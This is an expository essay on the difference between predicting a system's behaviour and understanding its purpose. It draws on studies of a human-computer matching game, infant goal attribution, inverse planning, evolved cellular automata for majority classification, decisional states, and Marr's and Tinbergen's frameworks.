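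The reduction is more convincing as a claim about evidence. If a supposed purpose made no difference to how we should expect a system, its makers or its users to behave, we would have little reason to believe in it. But that doesn't make knowing the purpose the same as knowing the predictions, just as knowing the clues to a crime isn't the same as knowing who committed it.

Someone who fully accepts the reduction can still distinguish the two kinds of understanding in practice. The visitor on the way to the airport knew the driver's goal but not the rules behind the turns. An observer with every rule written out, turn by turn, might never notice that all the routes ended at the same place.

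## What people work out when they watch an adaptive system

The matching game comes from an experiment in which fifty people played it and then tried to say what the computer had been doing. Terada and colleagues recruited adults aged 19 to 47 who were used to computers, and randomly assigned them to either the exact most-recently-used rule or the noisy version. Players had ten seconds to choose each mark, and the screen showed both sides' choices from the last five rounds. They thought they were helping to test how easy an online game was to use. The researchers also told them that the computer was cooperative and that a higher score would earn a better prize, worth about $30 for 45 points or more.

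In the noisy version, the computer broke the rule in five of the fifty rounds, but never in the first five or the last five. After the game, players rated whether the computer had chosen its marks strategically. Players who thought it had done so then described its strategy in their own words.

| | Exact rule | Noisy rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 50 | 43.7 | 31.4 |
| Round by which about 80% of players got a match | 6th | 35th |
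| Players who named the rule correctly | 72% | 52% |
| Players who found no strategy at all | 2 | 3 |
| Players who held one mark all game | 4 | 1 |

The difference in scores is much too large to be due to chance, but the difference in answers isn't statistically significant. With 25 people in each group, the 20-percentage-point gap in answers has a margin of error of about 26 points. The experiment was too small to tell whether noise made the rule much harder to identify or made no difference.

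### How players might find the rule so quickly

Strictly, no number of rounds can prove that the computer always copies. Terada and colleagues propose that people conclude it does by making two assumptions. A *deterministic bias* leads them to expect the computer to do the same thing whenever it is in the same situation, so one example of each situation is enough. A *Markov bias* leads them to expect its choice to depend only on the round before. Someone with both biases needs to see only what follows a heart, a spade and a diamond, which takes as few as three examples. There are nine situations to check if the person's last two marks might matter, and 27 if the last three might.

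With the exact rule, 15 of the 25 players had settled on a single mark within ten rounds, and 13 of those 15 went on to name the rule. It would be hard to do this so quickly without ruling out most of the possible algorithms in advance.

Terada and colleagues also infer the deterministic bias from the scores. They argue that players who were only estimating probabilities would lose about five points because of five broken rounds. The actual gap was 12.3 points, so they conclude that the noise confused players who had expected none.

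This inference is weak, because a player with no theory about the computer would show nearly the same gap. Suppose someone repeats any mark that has just matched and picks at random after a miss. Against the exact program, they miss the first round and then have a one in three chance each round of repeating their last mark, so they miss two more rounds on average. After that they never miss again, so they score about 47. Against the noisy program, every broken round can send them back to guessing, and they lose a little over two points each time on average. They score about 36, a gap of 11 points.

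This player's progress also looks like that of the real players. Their chance of a match passes 80% in the fifth round against the exact program, but stays near 73% against the noisy one until the broken rounds end. We would expect a gap of only five points from people who hold one mark from the start, because they would score 49 and 44. Terada and colleagues describe learning from reward as the simplest strategy for the game, but they don't work out what it would score.

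They also note that the lowest of the fifty scores was 19, above the 16.67 they calculate for random play, and take this to mean that nearly everyone thought the computer had some strategy. A random player's score typically varies by about three points either way, so the person who scored 19 might have been guessing. Most of the others clearly weren't, but a player can score well by repeating whatever works without knowing why it works.

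### Right and wrong answers from the same game

The players' descriptions are better evidence than their scores, because someone who only repeated successful marks couldn't have named the rule. But everyone who held one mark throughout named the rule correctly, even though the marks they saw after the first round fitted "always plays the same mark" just as well. Terada and colleagues think these players reasoned that a cooperative, adaptive computer would follow its user. If so, they inferred the rule from what they had heard about the computer's purpose, and nothing they saw in the game contradicted it. Two other players in the noisy group also began with a fixed mark, but changed it once the computer broke the rule. Prizes were based on points, so players who were winning had no reason to experiment.

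Three players of the exact version made a more surprising mistake. They said the computer was gradually lengthening its runs, with one diamond, then two spades, then three hearts. The computer was doing this, but only because the players had done it one round earlier, and they hadn't noticed that they were deciding when the mark changed. Their rule would have gone on predicting the computer's marks for as long as they kept to their own pattern. (In the companion paper, Terada and colleagues count four people who found a wrong rule. One of them thought the mark never changed and another saw two marks alternating, which leaves room for only two who saw lengthening runs.)

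The instructions told players that the computer was trying to help them score, so the experiment tested only whether they could discover the rule. In the companion paper, Terada and colleagues observe that people dealing with one another often know neither the other person's method nor their intention, yet seem to work out both almost at once.

### Infants watching reaches and jumps

To test whether infants understand purpose, psychologists have had to design experiments that don't rely on instructions. *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches* (Woo, 2023) describes the best-known one, which Amanda Woodward published in 1998. An infant watches a person reach repeatedly for one of two objects, such as a bear on the left rather than a ball on the right. Once the infant loses interest, the experimenter swaps the objects. The person then reaches either for the ball, which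 is now on the left, or for the bear, which is now on the right.

Woodward found that infants of six and nine months looked longer when the person reached to the old place, where the ball now was. Psychologists usually take longer looking as a sign of surprise, so the infants seem to have expected the person to go for the bear. "Reaches to the left" and "reaches for the bear" predicted the same movement before the swap but different movements after it. Nine-month-olds who saw an inanimate object, rather than a hand, touch the toy didn't react this way.

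Feiman, Carey and Cushman (2015) point out that a person who always takes the bear instead of the ball might want the bear or might be avoiding the ball. Researchers had usually assumed that infants would see the reach as an approach to the bear. *Nine-months-old infants do not need to know what the agent prefers* removed this ambiguity by starting with only one object, so the agent had no other object to avoid. The agent had to go round a wall to reach it. When a second object appeared, the infants still expected the agent to go to the first.

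*Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* (Gergely, Nádasdy and colleagues, 1995) had already used detours in a different test. Infants watched an animation in which a small ball jumped over a barrier to reach a larger ball. The experimenters then removed the barrier, and the small ball either went straight to the larger ball, which the infants had never seen it do, or jumped as before with nothing in its way. The infants looked longer at the familiar jump. A second group of infants had first seen the animation with the barrier behind the small ball, so the jump was pointless from the start. They looked equally long at both movements.

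This is a stricter test of purposive understanding than the swapped toys. An observer who had learned only that the ball jumps would expect another jump, while one who thought the ball wanted to reach its companion would expect it to take the straight path. In a 1993 draft, Gergely and colleagues argued that an experiment on this subject has to show that infants expect the most sensible way of reaching the goal in a situation new to them.

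The researchers first concluded that infants treat the ball as having intentions, but later experiments made them less sure. Infants of nine and twelve months reacted in much the same way when the ball flew over the barrier as if somebody had thrown it. The infants might therefore have been relating an action to its goal and to the obstacle without thinking about anybody's mind. *Teleological origins of mentalistic action explanations* (1998) illustrates the difference with two answers to why the chicken crossed the road. "To get to the other side" gives a purpose, which is enough for purposive understanding, while "It wanted to be on the other side" also attributes a desire to the chicken.

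### How well the infant results hold up

*Teleological Stance*, a student thesis (Wik, 2021), combined the results of fifteen published papers that used the detour test with a total of 1,020 infants. On average, infants looked longer at the unnecessary detour by 0.43 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. When the detour had been pointless from the beginning, looking times did not reliably differ.

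| Age of infants | Average effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| 3½ months | 0.19, not reliably different from zero |
| 6–7 months | 0.57 |
| 8–10 months | 0.32 |
| 12–14 months | 0.83 |

The real effect may well be smaller. A typical group had about twenty infants, and the smaller studies tended to report larger effects, as we would expect if journals rejected small studies that found no effect. Wik thinks the overall estimate is still sound because the analysis included a wide range of experiments, but that range doesn't make up for the unpublished ones.

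How infants interpret a pointless detour is also unclear. Gergely and colleagues suggested that infants stop trying to predict an agent that behaves inefficiently. Wik describes a 2017 experiment that makes this less likely. Six-month-olds watched an agent make high jumps over nothing, and then a low barrier appeared in its path. They looked longer when the agent kept jumping high than when it made a lower jump that would clear the barrier, so they still seemed to expect some efficiency, even though the agent had only moved inefficiently until then.

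Eye movements are less encouraging evidence. Infants who understand that a hand is going for the bear might be expected to look at the bear before the hand gets there. Cannon and Woodward (2012) reported that eleven-month-olds did so even after the objects had changed places. Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues (2019), in *Infants' perception of goal-directed actions*, tried to repeat this in five experiments with 144 infants of about twelve months. The first experiment used an animated fish, and the later ones moved step by step towards a close copy of the original film. Over the five experiments, the infants looked ahead to the old place 311 times and to the old goal 189 times. In the closest copy, the figures were 66 and 44. When the researchers analysed that experiment by the original method, the infants showed no reliable preference for either place.

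The two kinds of measurement can give conflicting results for the same infants. In Daum, Attig and colleagues' *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012), nine-month-olds looked longer when an animated agent went to a new object, as Woodward's infants had. But while waiting for the agent to reappear from behind a screen, they tended to look towards where it had gone before. They seem to have predicted the agent's path and then been surprised when it led to the new object.

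One explanation is that it's easier to recognise that an action doesn't fit a goal than to work out in advance what the goal requires. Another is that eye movements are a poor test of what infants expect. In *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021) worked with two of the original researchers and used the original films to show 160 two-year-olds an agent about to reach for something. Only about half looked to the right place, even when the agent had no false beliefs. Since two-year-olds fail this test so often, one-year-olds' failing it can't show that they don't understand goals. For now, the evidence that infants recognise purposes comes mostly from how long they look after an action.

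### Moving shapes and working backwards from actions

Adults can say what they think is happening. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed 34 students a short film of two triangles and a disc moving around a rectangle that had a door. They asked the students to write down what happened, and only one described it purely in terms of geometry. Most told stories about people fighting, chasing and hiding. But Heider and Simmel had arranged the movements, so the students may partly have recognised a story that the film suggested. The experiment shows how readily people describe movement in terms of purposes, but it doesn't measure how well they identify the right purpose, because there was no correct answer.

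Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum compared people's judgements with a mathematical standard in "Action Understanding as Inverse Planning" (2009). Their participants watched an agent move through a simple maze with three marked targets, and rated how likely each target was to be its goal. The researchers built a model that assumes the agent usually takes efficient routes and then uses Bayes' theorem to reason backwards:

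P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

For example, suppose the agent makes a helpful move with probability 0.8 and each of two unhelpful moves with probability 0.1, and all three targets start out equally likely. Two steps that help it towards both A and B, but not C, leave A and B at almost 50% each. A third step that helps it only towards A raises A to about 89%. If the next step helps it only towards B, A and B become equally likely again.

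Most people would probably favour B at that point, because they'd suspect that the agent had changed its mind. If the model includes a 20% chance before each new step that the agent picks its goal again at random from the three, B has a probability of 59% after the turn. Baker and colleagues found that a model in which goals can change fitted people's ratings in their first experiment better than one in which goals are fixed, with correlations above 0.9.

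People are therefore good at choosing between possible goals when the agent moves sensibly and the experimenter has marked the goals on a map. The participants didn't have to think of the goals themselves or consider whether the agent had one. The viewers who watched two people move a knotted rubber band had no possible goals to choose from, and most of them failed to work out what either person was trying to do.

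An agent's appearance can also affect how people try to understand it. Terada and Yamada (2017), in *Mind-Reading and Behavior-Reading against Agents with and without Anthropomorphic Features*, distinguish between predicting behaviour from what someone intends or feels and predicting it by linking what they do to what came before. Of four agents that looked different, people thought only the human-looking one had a mind and could vary its behaviour. In a repeated competitive game, people varied their own choices against the human-looking agent, but tried to find and exploit fixed habits in the mechanical ones. So the players in the matching game may have looked for a rule partly because they knew their partner was a computer.

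### Purposes that aren't there

People also see purposes where there are none. The developmental psychologist Deborah Kelemen found that young children often prefer to explain natural objects by what they are for, saying for instance that rocks are pointed so that animals can scratch themselves. Adults know better, but in 2009 Kelemen and Evelyn Rosset found that they were more likely to accept statements such as "The sun makes light so that plants can photosynthesize" when they had to answer quickly. Those who accepted this statement were right that plants use sunlight, but they mistook a useful effect for the reason the sun shines.

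Uncertainty seems to encourage such mistakes. According to *Seeing Minds in Others*, people tend to explain a machine's behaviour by its intentions when they know little about computers and have no better explanation, when they feel they lack control, or when the behaviour might be random. Lonely people also do this more. But people attribute more of a mind to some things than to others. In *Computer anthropomorphisation in a socio-economic dilemma*, players rated a human opponent as more capable of planning and acting than a computer, and a computer as more capable than a roulette wheel. They rated the computer and the wheel as equally capable of having feelings.

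In a well-known example of seeing too much purpose, Garry Kasparov saw superior intelligence in a Deep Blue move that a bug had reportedly produced at random. Terada and colleagues, who took the story from Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), write that the move was so pointless that the computer resigned one move later. Deep Blue's other moves had looked like those of a computer, and they suspect that this one impressed Kasparov because he couldn't explain it. Their earlier experiments had suggested that people are more likely to see a system as an agent when it departs from its routine.

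The story is second-hand and concerns one man's thoughts during one game, so it doesn't show how common the mistake is. The error it describes is also subtler than the one children make about rocks. Kasparov was right to think that Deep Blue's programmers had built it to win at chess. If the account of the bug is correct, his only mistake was assuming that this particular move served that purpose.

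### An experiment on both kinds of understanding

A researcher could test both kinds of understanding in the same people by changing the matching game so that players have to discover both the rule and the purpose. The game would show no score, and nobody would call the computer cooperative. Players would choose marks for fifty rounds against the most-recently-used rule, and half of them would face the noisy version. They would earn money for accurate answers afterwards, which would give them a reason to try different marks.

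Since the program's behaviour can't reveal its purpose, players would also see a log of six occasions on which the designers tried a new version against recorded players and either kept it or went back to the old one. The log would give the number of matches from each version without saying how any of them worked. It would end with the program that the players themselves had faced, and there would be three forms of it:

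| What the designers kept | Who the recorded players were | Correct answer about the purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Always the version with more matches | People who usually repeat their marks | To match |
| Always the version with fewer matches | People who rarely repeat their marks | To avoid matching |
| The version with more matches three times, and the one with fewer three times | A mixture of both | The log shows no purpose |

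If the designers had tossed a coin each time, they would have had only a 1 in 64 chance of choosing more matches all six times. Players could therefore identify a purpose from either of the first two logs without knowing the rule.

To test predictive understanding, the researcher would show players unfamiliar sequences, including ones where "most recently used", "most frequent" and "always heart" predict different marks. Players would give a probability for each possible next mark and receive the logarithmic penalty described earlier. The penalty would average 1.585 bits per answer for someone who knew nothing and divided the probability equally, and zero for someone who knew the exact rule.

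To test purposive understanding, the researcher would ask what result the designers wanted, if any, and what would count as the program failing. A last question would require both kinds of understanding. If the program's users all started playing heart, spade and diamond in rotation, would the designers want to replace it? A player would need to know the rule to work out that the matches would stop, and the purpose to tell whether anybody would mind.

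Half the players would see the log before the game and half after it. If those who saw it first predicted better, that would suggest that knowing a purpose helps people find the rule, as it may have done for the players who held one mark. The noise would test the reverse, because it makes the rule harder to find but doesn't affect the log. If players in the noisy group were also worse at naming the purpose, then finding the rule probably helps people recognise its purpose.

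The experiment would need more people than Terada and colleagues had. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 72% to 52% in correct answers, a researcher needs about 92 players at each level of noise, or 184 altogether. About sixty players would see each log. Any who named a purpose after seeing the third log would be making the same mistake as people who say that pointed rocks have a purpose. The researcher could check whether those players had also failed to find the rule.

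## Explaining how a rule achieves its result

An observer who knows the matching program's rule and purpose can easily connect them. The program copies the last mark, so it matches anyone who repeats a mark. In a more complicated system, someone could know all the rules and what they are for without knowing how they produce the result. Melanie Mitchell, James Crutchfield and their colleagues faced this problem in the 1990s at the Santa Fe Institute, a research centre for complex systems. They had used a computer to evolve programs that could often determine whether a row of cells held more 1s or more 0s, and then had to work out how the programs did it.

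### A table with 128 entries

The programs were *cellular automata*, which are rows of simple cells that all follow the same rule. *The Evolutionary Design of Collective Computation in Cellular Automata*, by Crutchfield, Mitchell and Das, describes a row of 149 cells, each holding a 0 or a 1, with its ends joined to make a circle. A cell's next value depends on its own value and those of its three neighbours on each side. These seven cells can form 2⁷ = 128 patterns, and a lookup table gives the next value for each one. All the cells update at once.

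If the row starts with more 1s than 0s, every cell should hold a 1 within 298 steps, and otherwise every cell should hold a 0. An ordinary computer could count the 1s, but here nothing keeps a total and no cell is connected to more than a small part of the row. Giving each cell the majority value among its seven cells doesn't work, because blocks of 1s and blocks of 0s form and then stay where they are. This rule scored zero when the researchers tested it. Others have proved that no single table of this kind can do the task perfectly for rows of every length.

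There are 2¹²⁸ possible tables, too many to try. The researchers searched them with a *genetic algorithm*, a method that imitates evolution. It started with 100 random tables and ran each one on 100 starting rows. A table's *fitness* was the proportion of rows it classified correctly, with no credit for ending nearly all 1s or nearly all 0s. The algorithm kept the best 20 tables unchanged and replaced the other 80 with new ones, each of which copied its entries up to a random point from one survivor and the rest from another. Each entry in a new table then had a 1.6% chance of flipping. The algorithm repeated this for 100 generations, with new starting rows each time, and the researchers ran the whole process 300 times.

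If a coin toss decides each cell, nearly every row is close to half 1s, which makes it hard to classify. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das (1996), in *Evolving Cellular Automata with Genetic Algorithms*, report that the algorithm rarely found good tables when it had to start with such rows. They therefore evolved the tables on rows with anything from no 1s to all 1s, and kept the coin-toss rows for a harder test afterwards. The runs produced three strategies, and the next table gives the test results for one example of each:

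| Strategy | Runs out of 300 | Correct with 149 cells | With 599 cells | With 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always give the same answer | 11 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Look for a long block and expand it | 280 | 65.6% | 52.3% | 50.4% |
| Compare the sizes of regions | 9 | 77.5% | 74.0% | 72.8% |

The block-expanding rule turns the whole row to 1s unless the initial row contains a block of about eight adjacent 0s, which then spreads until it fills the row. Such blocks are more common when most cells are 0s, so in a short row their presence is a fair guide to the majority value. In a long row they are likely to occur by chance whichever value is in the majority.

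Anyone who has a table can calculate every later row from any starting row, so their predictive understanding is complete. But the table contains no reference to majorities, and the strategy is hard to find in it. For example, a parent table and its child, from the family that led to the best rule above, differ in only three of their 128 entries. The parent classifies 59.5% of the coin-toss rows correctly and the child 69.1%, but reading the three entries gives no obvious reason for the improvement.

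### Regions, particles and collisions

To find the reason, the researchers printed successive rows one beneath another, with 1s in black and 0s in white. Under the rule that scored 77.5%, the row soon settles into black regions, white regions and regions where black and white cells alternate. In computational mechanics, these are called *regular domains*. The same pattern can occur anywhere along them, and the rule always turns the pattern into itself. This leaves very little to explain inside the regions, so the researchers filtered them out and studied the boundaries.

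A boundary that keeps its form as it moves is called a *particle*, although nothing physical travels along the row. This automaton has six types of boundary:

| Left of the boundary | Right of the boundary | Movement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | White | None | Stays until another boundary reaches it |
| White | Black | Splits at once | Opens a chequered region |
| White | Chequered | 1 cell per step to the left | Uses up the white region |
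| Chequered | Black | 1 cell per step to the right | Uses up the black region |
| Chequered | White | 3 cells per step to the left | Spreads white |
| Black | Chequered | 3 cells per step to the right | Spreads black |

Suppose the row has settled into 84 white cells with 65 black ones to their right. A chequered region opens between them and grows by one cell per step in each direction. After 65 steps it has used up the black region, but 19 white cells remain. Its right-hand edge has now reached the stationary boundary at the far end of the black region. This collision produces the fast boundary that spreads white. The white region still loses one cell per step at one end, but it gains three at the other, so it fills the remaining 130 cells in another 65 steps. The row is then entirely white, which is the right answer. (These numbers follow from the published speeds, treating the boundaries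 as having no width.)

The two edges of the chequered region start at the same place and move at the same speed, so whichever collides first must have crossed the smaller region. The first collision therefore identifies the smaller region without any cell having counted anything. In this sense, the particles carry information about the regions they come from, and a collision combines it. The new boundary has to move faster than the old one because the row can become a single colour only after the new boundary catches up.

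Rows usually settle into more than two regions, and the automaton then makes many local comparisons. For example, a row might contain 10 white cells followed by 14 black ones, with black to the left and white to the right. The chequered region replaces the last white cell after 10 steps and the last black cell after 14. Each collision sends a fast boundary inwards, and these two boundaries meet after 16 steps. They form a new stationary boundary, with 18 of the 24 cells black and 6 white. Its position depends on how much larger the black region was, and it affects later collisions with particles from farther away.

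The same description explains the three altered entries. In the parent rule, the boundary with black on its left and white on its right moves right at a third of a cell per step, so a black region can displace a larger white one. In the child rule, this boundary stays still, so neither colour has an advantage.

The particle description also explains the rule's mistakes. Sometimes the row settles into regions with the wrong majority. One row began with 48% black cells, but after eight steps it had 65 cells in black regions and only 44 in white ones. The particles compared these regions correctly, so the final result was wrong. At other times the row settles with the right majority, but small black regions surrounded by white disappear before they can be counted in the larger comparison. Crutchfield and colleagues found that this second mistake becomes more common in longer rows, which is why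 the score falls from 77.5% to 72.8%.

### How well the particles predict performance

A description like this could be persuasive and still leave out something important. Hordijk, Crutchfield and Mitchell (1998), in *Mechanisms of Emergent Computation in Cellular Automata*, tested the description by building models that contained only regions, particles and collisions. They ran each automaton from 10,000 random rows until the row had settled, and measured how often each type of particle appeared. The models placed particles at random with these frequencies, moved them at their known speeds and replaced colliding pairs with the products of the collision. If a collision could have more than one outcome, the models picked one at random using the measured probabilities. Particles in the models had no width, and collisions took no time.

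They tried this with five automata for the majority task and five for a synchronisation task, in which all the cells should end up switching between 0 and 1 together. One automaton from each group used a trivial or unsuccessful strategy, and its model matched it exactly. The other eight gave these results:

| Task and automaton | Automaton correct | Model correct | Difference in percentage points |
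|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, second | 51.5% | 52.9% | +1.5 |
| Majority, third | 54.9% | 54.1% | −0.8 |
| Majority, fourth | 69.2% | 74.5% | +5.2 |
| Majority, fifth | 77.0% | 76.9% | −0.1 |
| Synchronisation, second | 31.6% | 33.2% | +1.6 |
| Synchronisation, third | 50.6% | 49.2% | −1.4 |
| Synchronisation, fourth | 99.9% | 96.6% | −3.4 |
| Synchronisation, fifth | 100.0% | 96.0% | −4.0 |

The model fits the fourth majority automaton worst. This automaton uses the child's table with three entries changed. Crutchfield and colleagues trace the error to a long-lasting pattern that eventually disappears and wasn't in the model's list of regions. On rows with this pattern, the model covers only the last stages, which the automaton usually gets right, so the model's score is too high.

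In the best synchronising automata, one region has a zigzag pattern that repeats every four cells. This pattern can never fill the real row, because the row has 149 cells and 149 isn't divisible by four. The model leaves out the spacing, so the pattern can fill its row, and it then records a failure that couldn't have happened.

These errors are small for such a simplified model, and Hordijk and colleagues could connect most of them to particular simplifications. But the models used particle frequencies measured from the same automata, so they didn't predict performance from the lookup table alone. The comparison also concerns averages, so an automaton and a model that each get 77% of rows right could still disagree on as many as 46% of them. A stricter test would start the model with the particles from a particular row and check whether it gave the same answer as the automaton.

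### What the researchers already knew

Mitchell, Crutchfield and their colleagues chose the task themselves, so they did not have to discover the purpose. *Revisiting the Edge of Chaos* (Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield, 1993) distinguished intrinsic from "useful" computation, much as Marzen later did. An observer can detect intrinsic computation without knowing of any use for it.

Much of the particle analysis is intrinsic in this sense. The same methods work on rule 18, a simple automaton that nobody designed for a task. Its output looks random, but in most places every second cell is a 0. Filtering out this pattern revealed particles that wander at random and destroy each other when they meet. An observer could also have found all six boundaries in the evolved automaton, and their speeds, without knowing that anyone cared about majorities. They might even have noticed that the final colour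 usually matches the starting majority.

The collisions alone could not have shown that the other 22.5% of rows were mistakes. The evolved rule behaves very much like one published in 1978 by Peter Gács, Georgy Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin, who designed it to study how a row of cells could compute reliably. Someone who understood every collision in both automata would still need to know their histories to say that the evolved rule was for classifying majorities and the 1978 rule wasn't.

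As in the matching game, whether a rule counts as good depends on the standard of success. Under rule 184, another simple automaton, the row settles into alternating cells, interrupted by blocks of two or more cells with whichever value began in the majority. An observer who reads the answer from those blocks is always correct. By the original standard, rule 184 fails on the same rows because they don't become a single colour.

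### States that call for the same decision

A standard of success can also change which of a system's states are worth distinguishing. Brodu (2011), in *Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States*, starts with causal states, the classes of past histories that give the same prediction of the future. He then adds a utility function U(y, z), which scores the result of acting on prediction y when z is what happens. In causal state s, the expected utility of acting on y is

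Σ U(y, z) P(z | s)

added up over every possible outcome z. Two causal states belong to the same *decisional state* if they have the same best predictions and the same expected utility from acting on them.

Brodu gives the example of someone deciding whether to put equipment outdoors. The equipment scores 1 outdoors in sunshine and −2 outdoors in rain. Indoors, it scores −1 in sunshine, because the owner has missed a chance to use it, and 0 in rain. With these scores, the owner should put it out if the chance of sunshine is above 50%. If rain did more damage, and equipment outdoors in rain scored −6, the chance would have to be above 75%, even though the weather and the forecast were the same.

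The matching game can show how two utility functions group the same states differently. Suppose a person's next mark depends only on their last one, with the probabilities below, and isn't affected by the other player's choices. The person's play then has three causal states. In one version of the game, the other player scores a point for choosing the same mark. In the other version, they score a point for choosing the same colour, with hearts and diamonds both red. The last two columns give the best choice and its expected score:

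| Person's last mark | Chance of heart next | Chance of spade next | Chance of diamond next | When marks must match | When colours must match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | Heart, 0.6 | Heart or diamond, 0.6 |
| Spade | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | Heart, 0.6 | Heart or diamond, 1 |
| Diamond | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Diamond, 0.6 | Heart or diamond, 0.6 |

When marks must match, the states after a heart and after a spade form one decisional state, and the state after a diamond forms another. When colours must match, the states after a heart and after a diamond form one decisional state, and the state after a spade forms the other. Remembering the exact causal state takes about 1.56 bits on average. Remembering the decisional state takes about 0.86 bits in either game, but players have to remember different things in each game.

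In the colour game, the best choice is always a red mark, and the state after a spade is separate only because success is then certain. That certainty would matter to a player who could decide how much to stake on each round, but a player who only had to choose a mark could treat all three states as one. Brodu has a separate name, iso-prediction states, for groups that share the same best predictions, whatever the expected score.

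Grouping the states also loses information. If marks must match, a player who remembers only that the last mark wasn't a diamond can't tell whether a diamond might come next. The chance of a diamond is zero after a heart but 40% after a spade. The player can still make the best choice now, but would need the causal states to predict as well as possible when that choice will change.

An observer who knows the causal states has enough information to play either game, because no utility function of this kind requires a finer division. But the person's marks don't show which game they are playing. As Brodu puts it, the utility function "encodes external information not available in the original data". He applied the same idea to a photograph, in which background speckle may or may not be noise, depending on what somebody wants from the picture. He predicted each pixel from the 20 around it. When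 he allowed errors of up to seven shades of grey without penalty, much of the speckle disappeared from the filtered picture while the outlines remained.

### Marr's levels and Tinbergen's questions

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels of explanation for an information-processing system. The computational level concerns what the system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm concerns how the system represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The level of implementation concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps.

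Purposive understanding means knowing why a system behaves as it does, which belongs to Marr's computational level. Predictive understanding means knowing what the system will do next, and it has no level of its own because an observer could make the prediction from the physical parts, the algorithm or a complete list of inputs and outputs. Explaining how the rules achieve their purpose usually belongs to the middle, algorithmic level. Crutchfield and colleagues place their particles there, and compare reading the lookup table to studying how a calculator finds square roots by following the electrons in its circuits. They also think Marr overlooked the possibility that a system's representations could emerge from its own dynamics, as the particles do, without anyone designing them.

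In 1963, the biologist Niko Tinbergen listed four questions to ask about an animal's behaviour. They can also be asked about the evolved automaton:

| Tinbergen's question | Answer for the evolved automaton | Type of understanding |
|---|---|---|
| What causes the behaviour now? | The current row and the lookup table, or the particles at a higher level | Predictive, if the answer covers every case |
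| What is its survival value? | It classifies majorities, which earned its ancestors a place in the next generation | Purposive |
| How does it develop during an individual's life? | It doesn't, because each automaton keeps one table throughout | Neither |
| How did it evolve? | Through a series of changes to the table over 64 generations | Neither by itself, but it is evidence about purpose |

Tinbergen's list has no separate question for Marr's middle, algorithmic level. The particles and the lookup table both count as causal explanations of the behaviour, but only the particles make it clear why the behaviour has survival value.

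### Whether to start with the purpose

Starting with a supposed purpose can lead an observer to look for the mechanism they expect. The block-expanding automata classified about 90% of the rows correctly while they were evolving. Somebody who knew this, and knew what the researchers wanted, might spend a long time looking for a mechanism that compares distant parts of the row, but none exists. The genetic algorithm rewarded correct answers on rows of 149 cells, many of which were easy to classify, and detecting a block of eight was good enough.

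A feature can also have no function, though an observer might assume it has one. Chequered regions had appeared in this family of automata by the eighth generation, long before they were useful. The researchers tested this by changing the table entries that let the pattern spread, and the automaton's fitness stayed at 61%.

Without a task, an observer cannot tell which features matter. A single run of 298 steps contains more than 44,000 cell values, and anyone could find any number of patterns in them. Jonas and Kording had the same difficulty with the microprocessor they studied.

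A general measure of complexity may not help either. In 1988, the physicist Norman Packard evolved automata for the majority task and looked at the proportion of 1s in their tables. He found that the proportions clustered around roughly a quarter and four-fifths, which were thought to mark a transition between order and chaos, and took this as evidence that complex computation happens there. Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield couldn't reproduce this result and attributed it to how he set up his genetic algorithm. They argued from the requirements of the task that about half the entries in the most successful tables should be 1s. The rule that scored 77.5% fits this prediction, with 1s in 63 of its 128 entries.

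A reasonable compromise is to guess the purpose and then look for conditions in which the guess could fail. Tests on longer rows show that the block-expanding automata don't really compare majorities. Similarly, the researchers suppressed the chequered pattern again, this time in an automaton from the seventeenth generation. Its fitness fell from 92% to 86%, and its score on the coin-toss rows fell from 59.5% to 54%. They needed to know the task to measure this effect, but knowing the task didn't guarantee that they would find one, and they had found none in the same test on an automaton from nine generations earlier.
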